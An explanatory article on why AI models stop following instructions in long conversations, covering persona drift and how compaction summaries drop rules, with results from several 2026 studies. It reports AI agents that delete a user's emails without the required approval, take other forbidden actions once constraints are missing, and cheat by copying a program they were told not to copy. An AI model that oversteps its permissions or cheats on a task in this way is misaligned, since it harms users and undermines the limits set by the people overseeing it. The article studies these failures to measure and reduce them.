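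*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several kinds of reminder. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD who describes a school day to a friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them written by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. The average score started between 26 and 28 in every condition.

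| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 |
| Two sentences, on a fixed schedule | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences, after a drop in the score | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description of the student, on a fixed schedule | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description, after a drop in the score | 38% | 12.9 |
| New instruction about particular behaviors, after a drop in the score | 87% | 18.9 |

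The two-sentence reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better, which suggests that the model benefits from having the details close by. Sending reminders after a measured change in the score had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it led to more reminders.

Another model wrote each instruction in the last row after seeing the student's current score on every symptom and the score it should have had. The instructions therefore included information about what had gone wrong, which the original persona did not, and directly targeted the scale that the judges used, so this row isn't a strict test of the prompting explanation.

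The percentages cover only the decline after turn 8, when reminders could first have an effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points in all, roughly 8 of them by turn 8. Each reminder also stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedules, scores held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across the intervals without one, which include the early drop. Leaving the reminders in the context might have worked better.

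A persona also defines the expected behaviour less strictly than a rule does. A model playing a student who has already described forgetting some homework may have less reason to bring it up again, so a falling score doesn't always mean the model has stopped following its instructions.

### When a summary replaces the rule

These remedies can help only if the rule is still in the context. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, can remove it. If the summary leaves out "no bullet points", the model writes the next report without that rule in its input.

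Wang and colleagues showed this with an email agent, after an agent reportedly deleted a user's emails. They told gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted that instruction.

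The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing rule thus explains much of the problem but not all. One summary had turned the task into deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent could follow that description instead of a restated rule.

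The same researchers measured how often summaries keep a rule, using the three kinds of history in the table above. The average was 17%, but this combines very different methods. Two didn't use a language model to write a summary. One kept only the last five turns, the other selected individual words, and both almost never retained the rule. Summaries written by open models kept it about 9% of the time, and those by GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini worked with longer histories of 220,000 tokens.

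### Telling the summarizer to keep constraints

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to one summary prompt, telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. On the chat histories, this raised the share of summaries that included the rule from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adherence rose by 11 and 15 points, respectively.

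Another prompt already had a section headed "Constraints & Preferences". With it, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in web research, where the history has only one or two user messages, but 6.7% in chat. Chat histories of the standard length average 257 user messages, and the open models' summaries of them are about 400 to 600 tokens long. A summarizer that has to fit so many unrelated requests into so little space may drop a rule even after identifying it.

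A rule's position also affects whether it survives compaction. In the tool-using agent's histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. When the researchers halved the length of the history, these figures became 59%, 70% and 81%. The request for a summary comes at the end, so rules closer to it survived more often. The summariser had received the rules it dropped, so the explanations for other broken instructions could apply here too, whether dilution, distance or training.

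With the same histories and a different summary prompt, introducing the rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised how often gpt-oss-120b kept it from 9% to 22%. Repeating the rule in more messages also helped, though most of the gain came by the tenth copy and little came after the thirtieth.

In the most successful remedy, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived, rather than the long history, and added any standing rule to a list. The software attached this list to the end of the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and adherence rose to between 93% and 96%. Part of the improvement comes from placement, because the list appears immediately before the new request.

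Some products keep certain instructions outside the summary. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to put any rule that must survive compaction in a file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. But Anthropic says Claude treats this file as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action whatever Claude decides, users have to set up a hook, which is software that runs before the agent uses a tool.

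### Real coding sessions

Rules survive more often in real work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 of real users' Claude Code sessions in which the history was compacted at least once. A model extracted 269 constraints that were still in force, and another check found 81% of them in the next summary. A judge from a different model family found 75.5%.

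Summaries dropped some kinds of constraint much more often than others. They omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do.

Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to models writing summaries to continue the task, which an agent can do without knowing the limits it was given. Files add to the difference because an agent may still find a requested button in the code if the summary omits it, while an instruction like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

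Repeated compaction gives a rule more chances to disappear, because once one summary loses it, the next has nothing to copy it from. In a second experiment, agents had to rebuild a program but could not copy the original, use the internet or derive their version from the original code. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints.

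However, part of this increase may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. In the setting with the most frequent compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about 5 times. Few late summaries can therefore come from Opus, which would raise the average number of dropped rules even if no model got worse.

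The loss of the rules also doesn't explain why agents began to cheat, because they started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent that is already copying the original has little reason to write down the rule against it.

### Removing only the rule

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose which constraints a summary would contain. Five models carried out simulated office and software tasks in which a forbidden action became available partway through. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a program but wait for the release owner's approval before restoring it. The models always had an allowed way to complete each task.

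In four of these tasks, with 100 runs per condition, the agents behaved as follows:

| What the agent received | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the constraints | 0% |
| Summary that left them out | 87% |

The task, tools and pressure to finish were the same in all three conditions, so the harm came from removing the constraints rather than from shortening the history itself.

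The 87% shouldn't be taken as typical, because Ying and colleagues chose these four tasks for having produced many violations. The rate over all ten tasks in that part of the study was 62%. They also removed the constraints deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real summaries omit them. Nor do these violations count as disobedience, since the agents never received the rules. Across the ten tasks, the rate without the constraints ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7, so some models were much more cautious than others when nobody had told them to wait.

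In six other tasks, agents with the full constraints still took a forbidden action in 9.33% of the runs where one was available, compared with 55% when the constraints were missing.

### Telling a deletion from a failure to obey

Telling these cases apart requires the full text that the model received for the reply in question, including the system prompt, any summary and any files that the software inserted. The conversation on the user's screen isn't enough, because it may still show a rule that the software has removed from the context. The summary alone isn't enough either, because a rule missing from it may still be in the system prompt or an inserted file.

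If the rule is missing, the model could have obeyed it only by chance. The next step is to put the rule back and run the same request several times. In the email experiment, restating the rule prevented only some of the deletions, so a missing rule isn't necessarily the cause of the failure.

If the summary includes the rule, the failure is the same kind as any other in which a model has the rule and breaks it. Summaries don't prevent such failures. When GPT-5.4-mini summarized the web research histories, it kept the rule 98% of the time, but 14.3% of the answers still broke it, so at least 12% of all answers broke a rule that was in the summary. When the rule was at the very end, only 1% of answers broke it.

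A summary can also change a rule instead of dropping it. Salle and colleagues found that the summary contradicted 3 of 269 constraints. Anyone checking a summary should therefore compare its meaning with the original rule, not just search for the original words.

A model can follow a constraint even after compression has removed it from the history. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software projects. One compression method kept only 0.8% of them, yet the model chose the answer that followed the constraint 80.2% of the time, probably because it would usually have chosen that answer even without the constraint.

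Several published results don't show whether a model broke an instruction that was still in its context or one that had been removed. Canaverde and colleagues' accuracy figures combine replies written with the rule in context and replies written after truncation removed it. Salle and colleagues know which constraints were missing from summaries of real coding sessions, but they didn't measure whether the agents later broke them. For their larger tests, Wang and colleagues report the average share of rules kept and the average share of answers that followed them, but not how many wrong answers came after a summary that still included the rule. OpenAI warns that Markdown instructions become less effective in long conversations but provides no transcripts, so nobody outside the company can check whether the instructions were still in context.
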